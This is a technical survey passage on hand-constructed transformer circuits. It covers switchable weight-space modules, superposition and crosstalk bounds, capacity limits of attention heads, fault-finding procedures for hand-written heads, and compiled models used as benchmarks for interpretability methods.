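In *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026), an AI agent writes small modules by weight-space programming and attaches them beside a frozen model. While all the modules are off, the model's results are bit-for-bit identical to the original's, which is a stronger guarantee than any KL divergence can give. The guarantee ends when a module switches on, because all later tokens can depend on what the module wrote.

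The modules include a calculator that raised accuracy on four- and five-digit multiplication from near zero to 100%, and a mistake detector that makes the model reconsider, which raised its GSM8K score from 52% to 56%. To find useful modules, the agent reads the model's errors, picks an error pattern that a small program could fix, writes the module and keeps it if the score goes up. Nine modules raised Qwen3-0.6B-Base's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55%. Selecting modules by score can overstate their benefit unless the final test uses questions that were not used in the selection.

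Reinforcement learning with the modules attached can teach the model when to use them and to switch off broken ones. A model trained this way scored 80% on GSM8K, compared with 68% for one trained with reinforcement learning alone. The modules also work in some other models once the agent refits their input and output connections.

### Comparing the evidence of non-interference

| System | Test on the host | Result |
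|---|---|---|
| Sah's circuit in Granite | KL divergence; 80 continuations of 48 tokens | 0.0014; 40 identical |
| Sah's circuit in Qwen | KL divergence; 80 continuations of 48 tokens | 0.0007; 62 identical |
| Qwenputer | KL divergence | 0.0006, with a noise floor of 0.0005 |
| LM², 0.8B host | KL divergence; 16 continuations of 32 tokens | 0.00067; 15 identical |
| LM², 4B host | KL divergence; 16 continuations of 32 tokens | 0.00069; 11 identical |
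| Switched modules | Bit-for-bit comparison while off | Identical |

The systems that add width all cause small changes, but they can't be ranked by their numbers because the prompts and lengths differ. Sah's evidence is the broadest, since it also includes thousands of benchmark questions and unsuitable prompts. A test on 16 prompts could easily miss a fault that appears in one prompt out of a hundred.

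### Width, a switched module or an outside tool

An outside tool is the best default for exact computation. In Sah's comparison, a Python tool got every sum right without any change to the model's weights, and Qwenputer only roughly matched a Python tool. Building the computation into the weights makes sense when the model must run where it isn't allowed to run other code, when everything must fit in one model file, when pausing to call a tool would delay a batch of requests, or when the aim is to study constructed heads.

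If the computation must run inside the model, a switched module is preferable when there is a clear trigger and the software can run extra parts beside the host. The host is unchanged whenever the module is off, and a faulty module is easy to remove. The switch needs as much testing as the computation, as the newline fault in Rivadeneira Quintero's model showed.

Adding width suits a circuit that must pass intermediate results through many layers and run in software that accepts only ordinary model files. It requires the norm correction, a separate check of each host architecture, and tests of both the host and the circuit.

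## How far heads can be separated when dimensions are scarce

If a designer can't widen the residual stream as much as Chawla and Dhiman did, variables have to share dimensions, as they appear to do in trained models. The variables' subspaces are then no longer perpendicular, so the heads interfere with each other by an amount the designer can calculate.

### Crosstalk

Superposition stores $m$ variables in a stream with fewer than $m$ dimensions. Each variable has a value $b_i$ and a direction $u_i$ of length 1, and the stream holds the sum of all $b_i u_i$. Reading variable $k$ gives

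$$u_k \cdot x = b_k + \sum_{i \neq k} b_i\,(u_i \cdot u_k)$$

The sum on the right is the crosstalk. Suppose no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon$, at most $s$ other variables are active, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The crosstalk is then at most $s\varepsilon$, although it is usually closer to $\sqrt{s}\,\varepsilon$ when the overlaps have random signs. The rounding layer described earlier removes errors of up to 1/4, so it always restores yes-or-no values when $s\varepsilon \leq 1/4$. With overlaps of up to 0.05, five other variables can be active.

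The overlaps cannot all be tiny. The table of overlaps between $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions is a matrix of rank at most $d$ with 1s on its diagonal. For any matrix of rank $d$, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most $d$ times the sum of all squared entries, and therefore

$$d \;\geq\; \frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

A thousand variables need at least 91 dimensions to keep every overlap at or below 0.1, and at least 286 to keep it at or below 0.05. Random directions need more. In 400 dimensions their typical overlap is 0.05, but the largest overlap among a thousand of them is about 0.24, so a designer should check every pair.

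In the running example, heads M and C write four variables: three for the mirrored token and one for the fraction of x's. Squeezing them into three dimensions forces overlaps of at least 1/3. The best arrangement points the four directions at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where every overlap is −1/3. A later layer then reads these values:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
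| Correct token | x | c | a | x |
| Reading for x | 0.67 | −0.50 | −0.44 | 0.83 |
| Reading for a | −0.67 | −0.50 | 0.89 | −0.50 |
| Reading for c | −0.67 | 0.83 | −0.44 | −0.50 |
| Correct fraction | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Reading for the fraction | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

Although the overlaps are large, no information is lost. A threshold at zero picks out the right token everywhere. Every fraction is exactly 1/3 too low because exactly one of the three tokens is always present, so a bias of 1/3 corrects it. Crosstalk is harmful only if it varies with the input. If head M sometimes returned nothing, the corrected fraction would be 1/3 too high at those positions, and no fixed bias could correct both cases.

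### Compressing compiled models

*Tracr* (2023) studied this kind of sharing by shrinking the residual stream of compiled models. A single matrix $W$ maps the original stream to a smaller one, and every layer uses $W$ to write to the smaller stream and its transpose to read from it. *Tracr* froze all the compiled weights and trained only $W$ to make the compressed model match the original's final output and the output of each layer.

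The model that computes the fraction of x's has 14 dimensions and worked essentially as well with 6, but worse with fewer. In the version with 8 dimensions, the variables the task depends on (the input token x, the mark for x and the resulting fraction) mostly kept dimensions of their own, while the compression discarded the other input tokens, which the program never uses. The directions for the position codes overlapped, which does little harm because only one code is active at a time. The token x and the mark for x also shared some space, since they carry nearly the same information. Keeping the 8 directions with the most variance, a standard way to compress data, did not preserve the needed variables in the same way.

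The compressed sorting model matched the original less closely. It stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The team traced the difference to how each model stores the target position. The compiled model uses a one-hot vector, and the compressed model seems to use a single number. So even with every other weight frozen, training produced a different encoding that task accuracy did not reveal, and the compiler's labels no longer described the model correctly.

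Later benchmarks retrain the compiled weights instead of learning one projection, but this often breaks the program. Other researchers have looked for sharing in trained heads or worked out how much sharing a network can tolerate.

### Heads with several jobs

Heads can also be in superposition. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) describes two signs of this: several heads carry out one operation together, and one head takes part in several operations. The small models that confused "keep … in mind" with "keep … at bay" show the kind of error that can result when one head performs two operations.

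*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) trains models to solve $N$ regression tasks at once. With $2N$ heads, each task gets its own pair. With more than two heads but fewer than $2N$, some heads contribute to more than one task. In a model with three heads and two tasks, all three heads contributed to both.

The evidence from language models is thinner. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined a feature that responds to questions starting with "Which". Three heads in one layer each explained more than 10% of the feature's variance, and together they moved information from the earlier "Which". *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* estimates that about 25% of the operations it extracted are spread over several heads, though that figure depends on how the method divides attention into operations. In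 *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), heads that looked alike on average behaved differently on individual sequences, and their attention to the correct token levelled off near 0.8. The paper calls its evidence for superposition preliminary.

It is sensible to be cautious about apparent examples of attention-head superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the researchers who proposed the idea in 2023 thought they had a toy example, but later decided that it didn't quite qualify. Several heads that do the same thing may also just be redundant.

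### Packing many circuits into one network

Storing variables in overlapping directions is much easier than computing with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) credit Anthropic's 2022 toy models as the first examples of small networks that use superposition to reduce their loss. But those models do almost no computation. The paper's test case is computing the AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no inputs, only a few of which are on at once.

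The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs uses one neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_1+b_2-1)$, for each of the $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, still with a bias of −1. A later layer reads the AND of two inputs by averaging all the neurons connected to both. If both inputs are on, each of those neurons outputs at least 1. A neuron that is also connected to another active input introduces an error, but few of them are, so averaging keeps the total error small. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of $\log m$ when the inputs have separate dimensions, and roughly like $\sqrt m$ when the inputs are themselves in superposition.

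The errors could grow exponentially over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues put an error-correcting layer after each computing layer. A network of width $d$ can then run a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, on nearly all inputs that keep the circuit sparse. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of such tasks, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. The number of features it can store grows exponentially with $n$.

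*Circuits in Superposition 2* packs whole programs, rather than single ANDs, into one network. It corrects an earlier post in which the errors would have grown too fast. The programs are $T$ small feed-forward circuits of width $d$, and the large network has width $D$, too narrow to give each circuit its own neurons. At most $z$ circuits are active on any input. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto $S$ neurons of the large network, chosen so that no two circuits share more than one large-network neuron, and recovers its value by averaging the copies.

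The main error takes two layers to develop:

1. An active circuit's signal spills into inactive circuits through the neurons they share.
2. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights process this spillover, and some of it returns to the active circuits as noise.

A test with a single layer would therefore miss it. The typical error is on the order of

$$\sqrt{zT}\;\frac{d}{D}$$

and keeping every circuit reliable on every input limits their number to about

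$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed number of active circuits, this means that the small circuits can't have more weights in total than the large network does. The derivation assumes that inactive circuits ignore small amounts of noise, so circuits without a threshold need one added.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the idea with hand-set weights. It packed 557 circuits of width 4 into a network of width 1,000, which would fit only 250 if each had its own neurons. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector five times if its on/off variable is 1. With one circuit active, the average result beat a trivial guess for four rotations, but all 557 circuits beat it for only two. With three active, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation. Once the noise was large enough to switch on inactive circuits, they produced more noise, which switched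 on still more circuits.

A comment under the post says that the theory's predictions hold when $T(d/D)^2$ is below 0.004. At this network's size, that allows 250 circuits, as many as fit without sharing dimensions. If the same limit holds in a network ten times as wide, it would allow 25,000 circuits where 2,500 fit separately. So packing saves very little in small hand-built models, and separate dimensions remain the better choice for them.

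A stricter condition on the inputs can eliminate the error. *Ping pong computation in superposition* gives a construction that has no error when exactly one circuit is active, by moving its data between separate blocks of memory. The construction does not extend directly to several active circuits.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) points out that these constructions generally need sparse weights. It was unclear whether training produces anything similar. One toy network seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, but Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that it was instead mixing its inputs through a noisy residual stream. Removing the residual connection and training on the fourth power of the error does make the functions share neurons, with each function spread over five to seven of them.

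The results above are for feed-forward networks. For attention, *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* considers a head that must detect listed pairs of features, with one feature at the query position and the other at the key position. If each pair has its own key dimension, the head can check $d_k$ pairs. Using overlapping directions raises this to a number proportional to $d_k$ times the width of the residual stream, which is roughly the number of weights in the head.

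### What the key size limits

The score matrix of a head has rank at most $d_k$, the length of its queries and keys, however long the input is. What this rules out depends on the scores the head needs. Suppose a lookup must give its target a score of 1 and every other position a score within $\varepsilon$ of zero, and each of $n$ positions has a different target. Reordering the columns puts the 1s on the diagonal, and the inequality for overlaps applies again:

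$$d_k \;\geq\; \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

For a thousand positions, the head needs at least 16 dimensions with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and 91 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The rank-2 version of head M avoids this limit because its wrong scores only have to be lower than the right one, not close to zero. It needs fewer dimensions but more numerical precision, since at a thousand positions its scores reach a million while the gap between the right score and the nearest wrong one stays at 1. More precision does not get head C around the limit, because its selector needs exact ties. Adding heads does not produce one score matrix of higher rank, because each head applies its own softmax, but a designer can divide the queries among the heads. Extra layers do not change each head's limit, but they can split a task into easier lookups.

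*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) shows what trained heads do when key dimensions are scarce. Its small models had a head with 5 key dimensions and up to 10 pairs of features to match, each pair with a different target score. The pairs with high target scores mostly kept their own directions. The rest shared the head's weakest direction, where the model could no longer separate them and sometimes matched a feature with another pair's partner. A designer who runs out of key dimensions could do the same, sacrificing the least important matches.

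### Many small heads or a few large ones

A designer can put a fixed total number of key dimensions into one wide head or divide them among many narrow ones. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) compares these options on a task with $m$ items and an arbitrary list of $m'$ relations between the items. Given any selection of the items, one attention layer must find, for each selected item, the related items that were also selected.

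A lower bound follows from counting. If $D_K$ is the total key dimension of all heads and $d$ the width of the stream, the queries and keys have $2dD_K$ weights. With $b$ bits per weight, the layer can behave in at most about $2^{2bdD_K}$ different ways, and it needs a different behaviour for every possible list of relations. This gives

$$D_K \;\geq\; \frac{1}{2bd}\,\log_2\binom{m(m-1)}{m'} - O(1)$$

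which is of order $(m'/d)\log(m^2/m')$ when $b$ is fixed. A thousand relations among a thousand items take about 11,400 bits to specify, so a 64-dimensional stream with 8-bit weights needs about 12 key dimensions. More heads, wider heads, a wider stream and more bits per weight all help. Adler proves a bound of the same order for real-valued weights, where extra precision does not help, but that version requires weights of limited size and a fixed margin between related and unrelated pairs. Neither version covers models with several layers. The bounds also concern arbitrary lists. Regular patterns can be far cheaper, which is why head M manages with two dimensions.

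The number of heads matters because of crosstalk. In Adler's construction, each item is a random direction in the stream, and a head first has to work out approximately which item it is looking at. The other items leak into this estimate. For a head responsible for $B$ targets, the noise in its scores is about

$$\frac{B}{d}\,\sqrt{d_k \log m}$$

while the correct score grows in proportion to $d_k$. Take 512 items, each related to one other, in a stream of 64 dimensions. A single head responsible for all of them has 8 times the noise of a head responsible for 64, so it needs 64 times as many key dimensions. Eight small heads therefore do the job with an eighth of the total. Adler stresses that this comparison holds within the construction and does not rule out a cleverer single head.

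Softmax creates another problem for small heads, because a head that is not responsible for the current item still spreads its attention over the whole context. Adler adds up the attention weights of all heads and accepts a relation if the total exceeds 1/2. With eight heads and 16 items in the context, the seven idle heads together contribute about 7/16 to every item, close to the threshold. The theorem therefore requires a context that is long relative to the number of heads. A start token that absorbs the attention of idle heads should also work. Sharpening the softmax also requires wider heads, which reduces the advantage of many heads by a factor of $\log m$.

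The experiments support the theory. Adler trained the layer without softmax on lists where each item has one target, and looked for the smallest $D_K$ that gave an F1 score of at least 0.99. This minimum grew in proportion to $(m \log m)/d$ ($R^2 = 0.944$). The best heads were narrow, with a median of 11 dimensions, and with 512 items in 64 dimensions a single head never reached that score in the range tested. Multiple heads also did better in a full transformer layer with embeddings from the language model GPT-2, on a lookup among 6,144 tokens. With 256 or more key dimensions, single-head models either failed completely or stalled at about 81% accuracy, while models with several heads kept improving and were close to perfect at 512. However, when there were only 64 key dimensions in total, eight heads of 8 dimensions each were too narrow.

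### What one layer cannot do

Some tasks are impossible for a small single layer, however its heads are arranged. The proofs treat part of the input as a message that must pass through the heads, and count how many bits the heads can carry.

In the induction task, for example, the input has $k$ slots, each followed by an a or a c. One slot holds an x, the others hold dashes, and the input ends with another x. The model must return the letter that followed the earlier x. For "– a x c – a x", the answer is c.

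1. The last token is always x at the same position, so each head's query there is fixed.
2. A head's output is a weighted sum of values divided by a sum of weights. Both sums split into a part from the letters and a part from the slots.
3. In the first layer, the letters' part does not depend on where the x is. For $H$ heads with $d_v$ value dimensions, it consists of $H(d_v+1)$ numbers.
4. If two different rows of letters gave the same numbers, the model would return the same answer for both. It would then be wrong for one of them when x stands at a slot where they differ.

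The numbers must therefore distinguish all $2^k$ rows of letters. If each has $p$ bits,

$$H\,(d_v+1)\,p \;\geq\; k$$

The limit Hampe and colleagues found for dictionary lookup also concerns the product of heads, dimensions and precision, so increasing any one of them helps only in proportion. A larger feed-forward layer after the heads doesn't help, because it receives information about the letters only through the heads' outputs. A second layer removes the limit. The two-layer induction heads described earlier work at any length if the precision grows logarithmically with length.

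The bound is loose for models of ordinary size. Twelve heads with 64 value dimensions and 16-bit numbers give 12,480, so the bound excludes only inputs of about 25,000 tokens or more. It shows how the size of a single layer must grow, but it doesn't explain why a particular one-layer model fails on a short text.

The same argument works for two kinds of brackets, round and square. Suppose the input is $k$ pairs side by side, such as "( ) [ ]", followed by an end token. The opening brackets replace the letters. If two different sequences of opening brackets gave the same numbers, the model would accept both sequences with closing brackets that match only one. A model that recognises nested brackets must also handle these simple strings, so the same bound applies. More depth helps here too, as in the four-layer bracket program of Weiss and colleagues.

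The bound for brackets applies only to models that are right on every input. For the side-by-side strings, a designer can give each pair a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. One head then adds up these numbers, counting each as positive or negative depending on how the pair's brackets mismatch, or as zero if they match. A string with a mismatch has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a total of zero, so a small layer can almost always be right. Allowing errors helps much less with induction, where even 90% accuracy on random inputs requires the heads to carry about half as many bits as perfect accuracy does.

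## Checking the heads and finding faults

A designer who writes heads by hand has a specification of what each head should do, so every test can check a prediction. If the prediction fails, either the weights or the specification is wrong.

### A test procedure

Most of these tests are cheap in a small model, and the early ones make the later ones easier to interpret.

1. Compare each head's attention with its selector on every input of a small size. Dividing each selector row by its number of yes entries gives the expected weights. The running example has only $3^4 = 81$ inputs. With a sharpening factor of 10, no weight at positions 1 to 4 should be off by more than 0.0002. Heads M and C read only positions, so their attention must also be identical on all 81 inputs.
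2. Inspect the weight products between heads in different layers, as described earlier. Check each head's own query-key product too, which should be nonzero only for the pairs of variables the head is meant to compare.
3. Switch off one head by setting its output to zero, and confirm that only its own variable changes. Without head C, dimension 13 falls to 0 and dimensions 10–12 stay exactly as they were. Then compare what the next layer reads. Under RMSNorm, switching off head C raises the reading of the mirrored token at position 1 from 1.673 to 1.871.
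4. Swap one variable between two inputs and predict the output. Suppose the model runs on "BOS x a c x" but receives head C's output from "BOS c c a x". The fractions should become 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the mirrored tokens should still be x, c, a, x.
5. Test the longest allowed length, ties, empty selections and padding. Random inputs understate leakage. With one-hot codes, 1,000 positions and a factor of 10, head M leaks about 4% of its attention. Random tokens divide that among x, a and c, but if the target holds c and every other position holds x, all of it goes to x.
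6. Repeat the tests in the precision and software that the finished model will use. In bfloat16, $17^2 = 289$ rounds to 288. If head M uses the code with $j$ and $j^2$, position 17 then ties with position 16 when the head looks for position 16. The four-token example would never reveal this.

The swap in step 4 is called an interchange intervention. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) illustrate it with addition in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. A model computes 17 + 25 but receives the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0 instead of 1. If the chosen dimensions hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama 3.1 8B, a trained model, the best set of dimensions they found gave the predicted answer in only 65% of cases. A constructed model should reach 100%, because the designer decided where the carry goes.

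Compiled models need a check on the program as well. For each of the 121 compiled programs in *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) first run the program and compare its output with that of an ordinary Python function on 1,000 inputs. They then apply the compiler's own validator, compile the program, and repeat the 1,000 comparisons on the finished weights. A failure that appears only in the last step must therefore come from the compilation or the arithmetic.

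### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely causes | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only at long lengths | Leakage, a shrinking score gap, or numbers too large for the precision | Raise the sharpening factor, then repeat in 64-bit arithmetic |
| Averages slightly wrong, and worse after sharpening | Selected positions with unequal scores | Print the scores of the selected positions |
| Errors only with repeated tokens | Ties in a head that should read one position | Add a small bonus for later positions |
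| Errors only when one position meets two conditions | An OR selector in a single head | Look for a score of 2 where 1 was intended |
| Errors only when nothing matches | No default position, or a default that holds a value | Print what the head reads at BOS |
| Errors only on padded input | A head that counts PAD, or one that reads a fixed position | Move the same padding from right to left |
| Errors only when another head is active | Shared dimensions, an unwanted connection, or normalisation | Switch off the other head, then check the products and the normalisation factor |
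| Errors only in the finished software | Rounding, overflow or an approximate exponential | Compare each layer with a 64-bit run |
| Right answers with the wrong attention | A different mechanism, or inputs that are too easy | Swap variables between inputs |

### A stray weight in head C

Suppose one entry of $W_K^C$ is 0.05 instead of 0, where the row for position 1 meets the column for the token x. Every x now looks slightly like position 1, which head C selects from all four token positions. On "BOS x a c x", the head returns these fractions:

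| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fraction | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sharpening factor 10 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Sharpening factor 20 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

Switching off head M changes none of these numbers, so interference from head M is not the fault. Doubling the sharpening factor makes the errors larger. It would have reduced leakage, so the likely cause is unequal scores among the selected positions. Step 1 supports this, because head C's attention now varies between inputs even though its selector depends only on position.

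The query-key product then shows exactly where the fault is. Only entries whose row and column both stand for positions should be nonzero, but the column for x holds 0.05 times the factor in the rows for positions 1 to 4. Checking only the outputs could have missed the fault, because every fraction is still right on the 17 of 81 inputs that contain only x's or no x's.

### A default that holds a value

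Showing the second fault requires one more head, D, in the second layer. It should return the average of head C's fractions at all positions that hold an a, or 0 if there is no a. Like *Tracr*, it uses BOS as its default. It correctly returns 1/2 on "BOS x a c x", but on "BOS x c c x" it returns 0.4 instead of 0.

The first two steps of the procedure find no fault. Head D's attention all goes to BOS, as it should, and the weight products show only the intended connection from head C to head D. Switching off head C reveals the fault. With no `a` in the input, head D should return 0 whether or not head C is running, but its result drops from 0.4 to 0 when head C is switched off. Clearing head C's output at one position at a time then shows that only the output at position 0 affects head D's result.

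This fault occurs because head C writes 2/5 at BOS and head D reads that value as its default, as described in the discussion of start tokens. The designer can change one entry of $S^C$ so that BOS selects itself, instead of cancelling the value with a feed-forward layer. Head C then writes almost nothing at BOS, because the x dimension is 0 there. Only 15 of the 81 inputs reveal the fault, and a test set in which every input contains an a would miss it.

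### Why correct output is not enough

Two different mechanisms can give the same answers on every input a designer tries. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate although it stored the target position in a different form from the compiled model. Even the swap test can miss a second mechanism if the designer applies it only to the parts that are supposed to matter. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network that computes $3x+2$ perfectly. The one node assigned to the computation passes every swap, yet two other nodes also affect the output. The designer should therefore also swap the parts with no assigned role and confirm that the output doesn't change.

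A trained model can answer correctly using a mechanism very different from the expected one. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to predict the next bracket in sequences with two bracket types, nested up to four levels deep. After "( [ ]", for example, the only valid closing bracket is ")". The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets, so one would expect the second layer's head to attend to the last bracket still open.

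All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy on strings like those in training, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also differed from run to run. The average squared difference between two runs was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns.

Wen and colleagues also worked out what the second head needs, assuming that the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. A matched pair should have no effect on later predictions, so its two contributions have to cancel. This requires the difference in score between an opening bracket and its partner to be the same for every closing bracket that reads them:

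$$q \cdot (k_{\text{open}} - k_{\text{close}}) = q' \cdot (k_{\text{open}} - k_{\text{close}})$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are the queries of any two closing brackets. A stack meets the condition, but so does attending equally to everything. With equal attention, the values of "[" and "]" cancel in the average, leaving only those of the start token and the brackets that are still open. The feed-forward part can then find the deepest open bracket. Models with their attention fixed to be uniform reached more than 99% accuracy, even though their attention patterns contain no information about brackets.

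Individual weight matrices can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different functions can share any chosen weight matrix, if both are made by deleting weights from the same large random network. Their result concerns inspecting one component in isolation, so it does not make inspection useless. Rebuilding a whole model from its description, as Mehta and colleagues did, is one test that avoids this problem.

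A mismatch between attention and selector is a fault in a hand-written head, but in a retrained model it may only mean that retraining produced a different solution.

### Constructed models as answer keys

Interpretability researchers work in the opposite direction, from a network to its circuit. Many of their tools rank the connections between components by importance, and researchers can score these rankings on a constructed model, whose true circuit is known. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

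*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, which tests a model's connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output. On two compiled models, one that computes the fraction of x's and one that reverses its input, ACDC scored a perfect 1.000 when it replaced removed signals with zeros. When it replaced them with signals from other inputs, it scored 0.679 and 0.200, respectively.

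Head M's position codes, for example, are the same for every input, so replacing them with codes from another input has no effect, and the connection looks unused. Replacing them with zeros leaves the head with no target. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) concludes that the true circuit depends on the method of removal. All three tools it tested recovered both circuits perfectly when the correct circuits were defined using the same removal method as the tool. For a designer, zeros are better for testing whether a head uses a signal at all, and swaps are better for finding which signals vary with the input.

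### Are compiled models too tidy?

The standard objection to compiled models is that they are too easy and too strange. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the models' weights and activations are zero, that the models have no superposition, and that each performs a single task. Test scores support the objection. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), a method based on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, scored a perfect 1.0 on all four compiled tasks.

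Thurnherr and Scheurer reply that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which would make compiled models suitable for testing methods, though not for developing them. This is a reasonable argument for treating a method's failure on a compiled model as a warning. But ACDC's score of 0.200 on reversal came from the choice of replacement signals, so a failure needs an explanation before anyone discards the method.

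A second reply is to retrain the models so that their weights look more like those of ordinary trained models. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers with known circuits, nearly all derived from compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues train each new model to react as the compiled one does when they swap the same variable in both. They also swap the parts with no assigned role and penalise any change in the output. Without this penalty, parts outside the circuit still affected the output.

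On the 16 main models, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$), a difference that earlier tests had not shown. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, a faster method that estimates the effect of each connection from gradients. Some of the weaker results may be artefacts of the unusually small gradients in these models, which would handicap simpler gradient methods. The strict training may have caused these small gradients.

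How methods rank on such models does not reliably predict how they rank on language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits that EAP-IG found in trained models with more than 160 million parameters kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size kept 79–99%. Mueller and colleagues found that measuring the effect of every connection exactly gave the best result on one task in GPT-2, but on a constructed model for the same task it scored an AUROC of 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking. The best method on the constructed model scored 0.81. They suggest that the exact method had too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time misses their combined effects.

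A method can also have a high AUROC and still identify a circuit poorly. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trained a graph neural network on models with known circuits and tested it on 16 others, with a median AUROC of 0.946. But the median true circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections. When the method could keep no more connections than the true circuit has, a median of 53% of its choices were right and it found 46% of the true ones. Another method preserved the models' behaviour better but was no better at finding the known circuit, because other sets of connections can produce the same answers. The benchmark models need checking too. Of the 84 InterpBench models the team considered, one was defective and 48 had the same circuit as another.

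Similar problems affect test models that are trained rather than compiled. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares seven ways of training language models to have a known quirk. The training method strongly affected how easily interpretability methods could uncover the quirk, and a more realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret. A tool that succeeds on one kind of constructed model has therefore passed a minimum test, but its score is weak evidence of how it will do on a large trained model.

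### Replacing trained heads with programs

The comparison between attention and selector also works in reverse. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) started with the heads of trained models and looked for programs that match them. They showed a language model a summary of where a head attends and asked for a Python function that predicts the attention from the text alone. They then tried every program on every head and kept the best match. Writing the programs cost about $150.

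The measure of similarity divides the attention that two patterns share by the attention that either of them assigns:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the previous token and 0.2 on the first, a program that puts everything on the previous token scores 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. Fewer than 1,000 programs reached a median similarity as high as 70% on simple stories. The best program for a head was usually written for a different head, as it was for 95.8% of the heads in GPT-2.

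Hayes and colleagues then inserted the programs into the running models, starting with the best matches. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, and replacing 30–40% did not significantly reduce scores on question-answering tests. Programs from the wrong category raised perplexity by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced, so the models depend on where these heads attend.

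The programs replace only the attention pattern. Each head keeps its trained value and output matrices, so the experiment doesn't explain what the heads copy or where they write it. Some of the replaced heads also matter little. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone, probably because the first heads to be replaced were mostly attention sinks. A substantial fraction of heads matched no program better than 60%, and BERT, which has no causal mask, was the hardest model to describe. Heads whose attention depends on what earlier layers computed may be especially hard to capture, since the programs take only the text as input.
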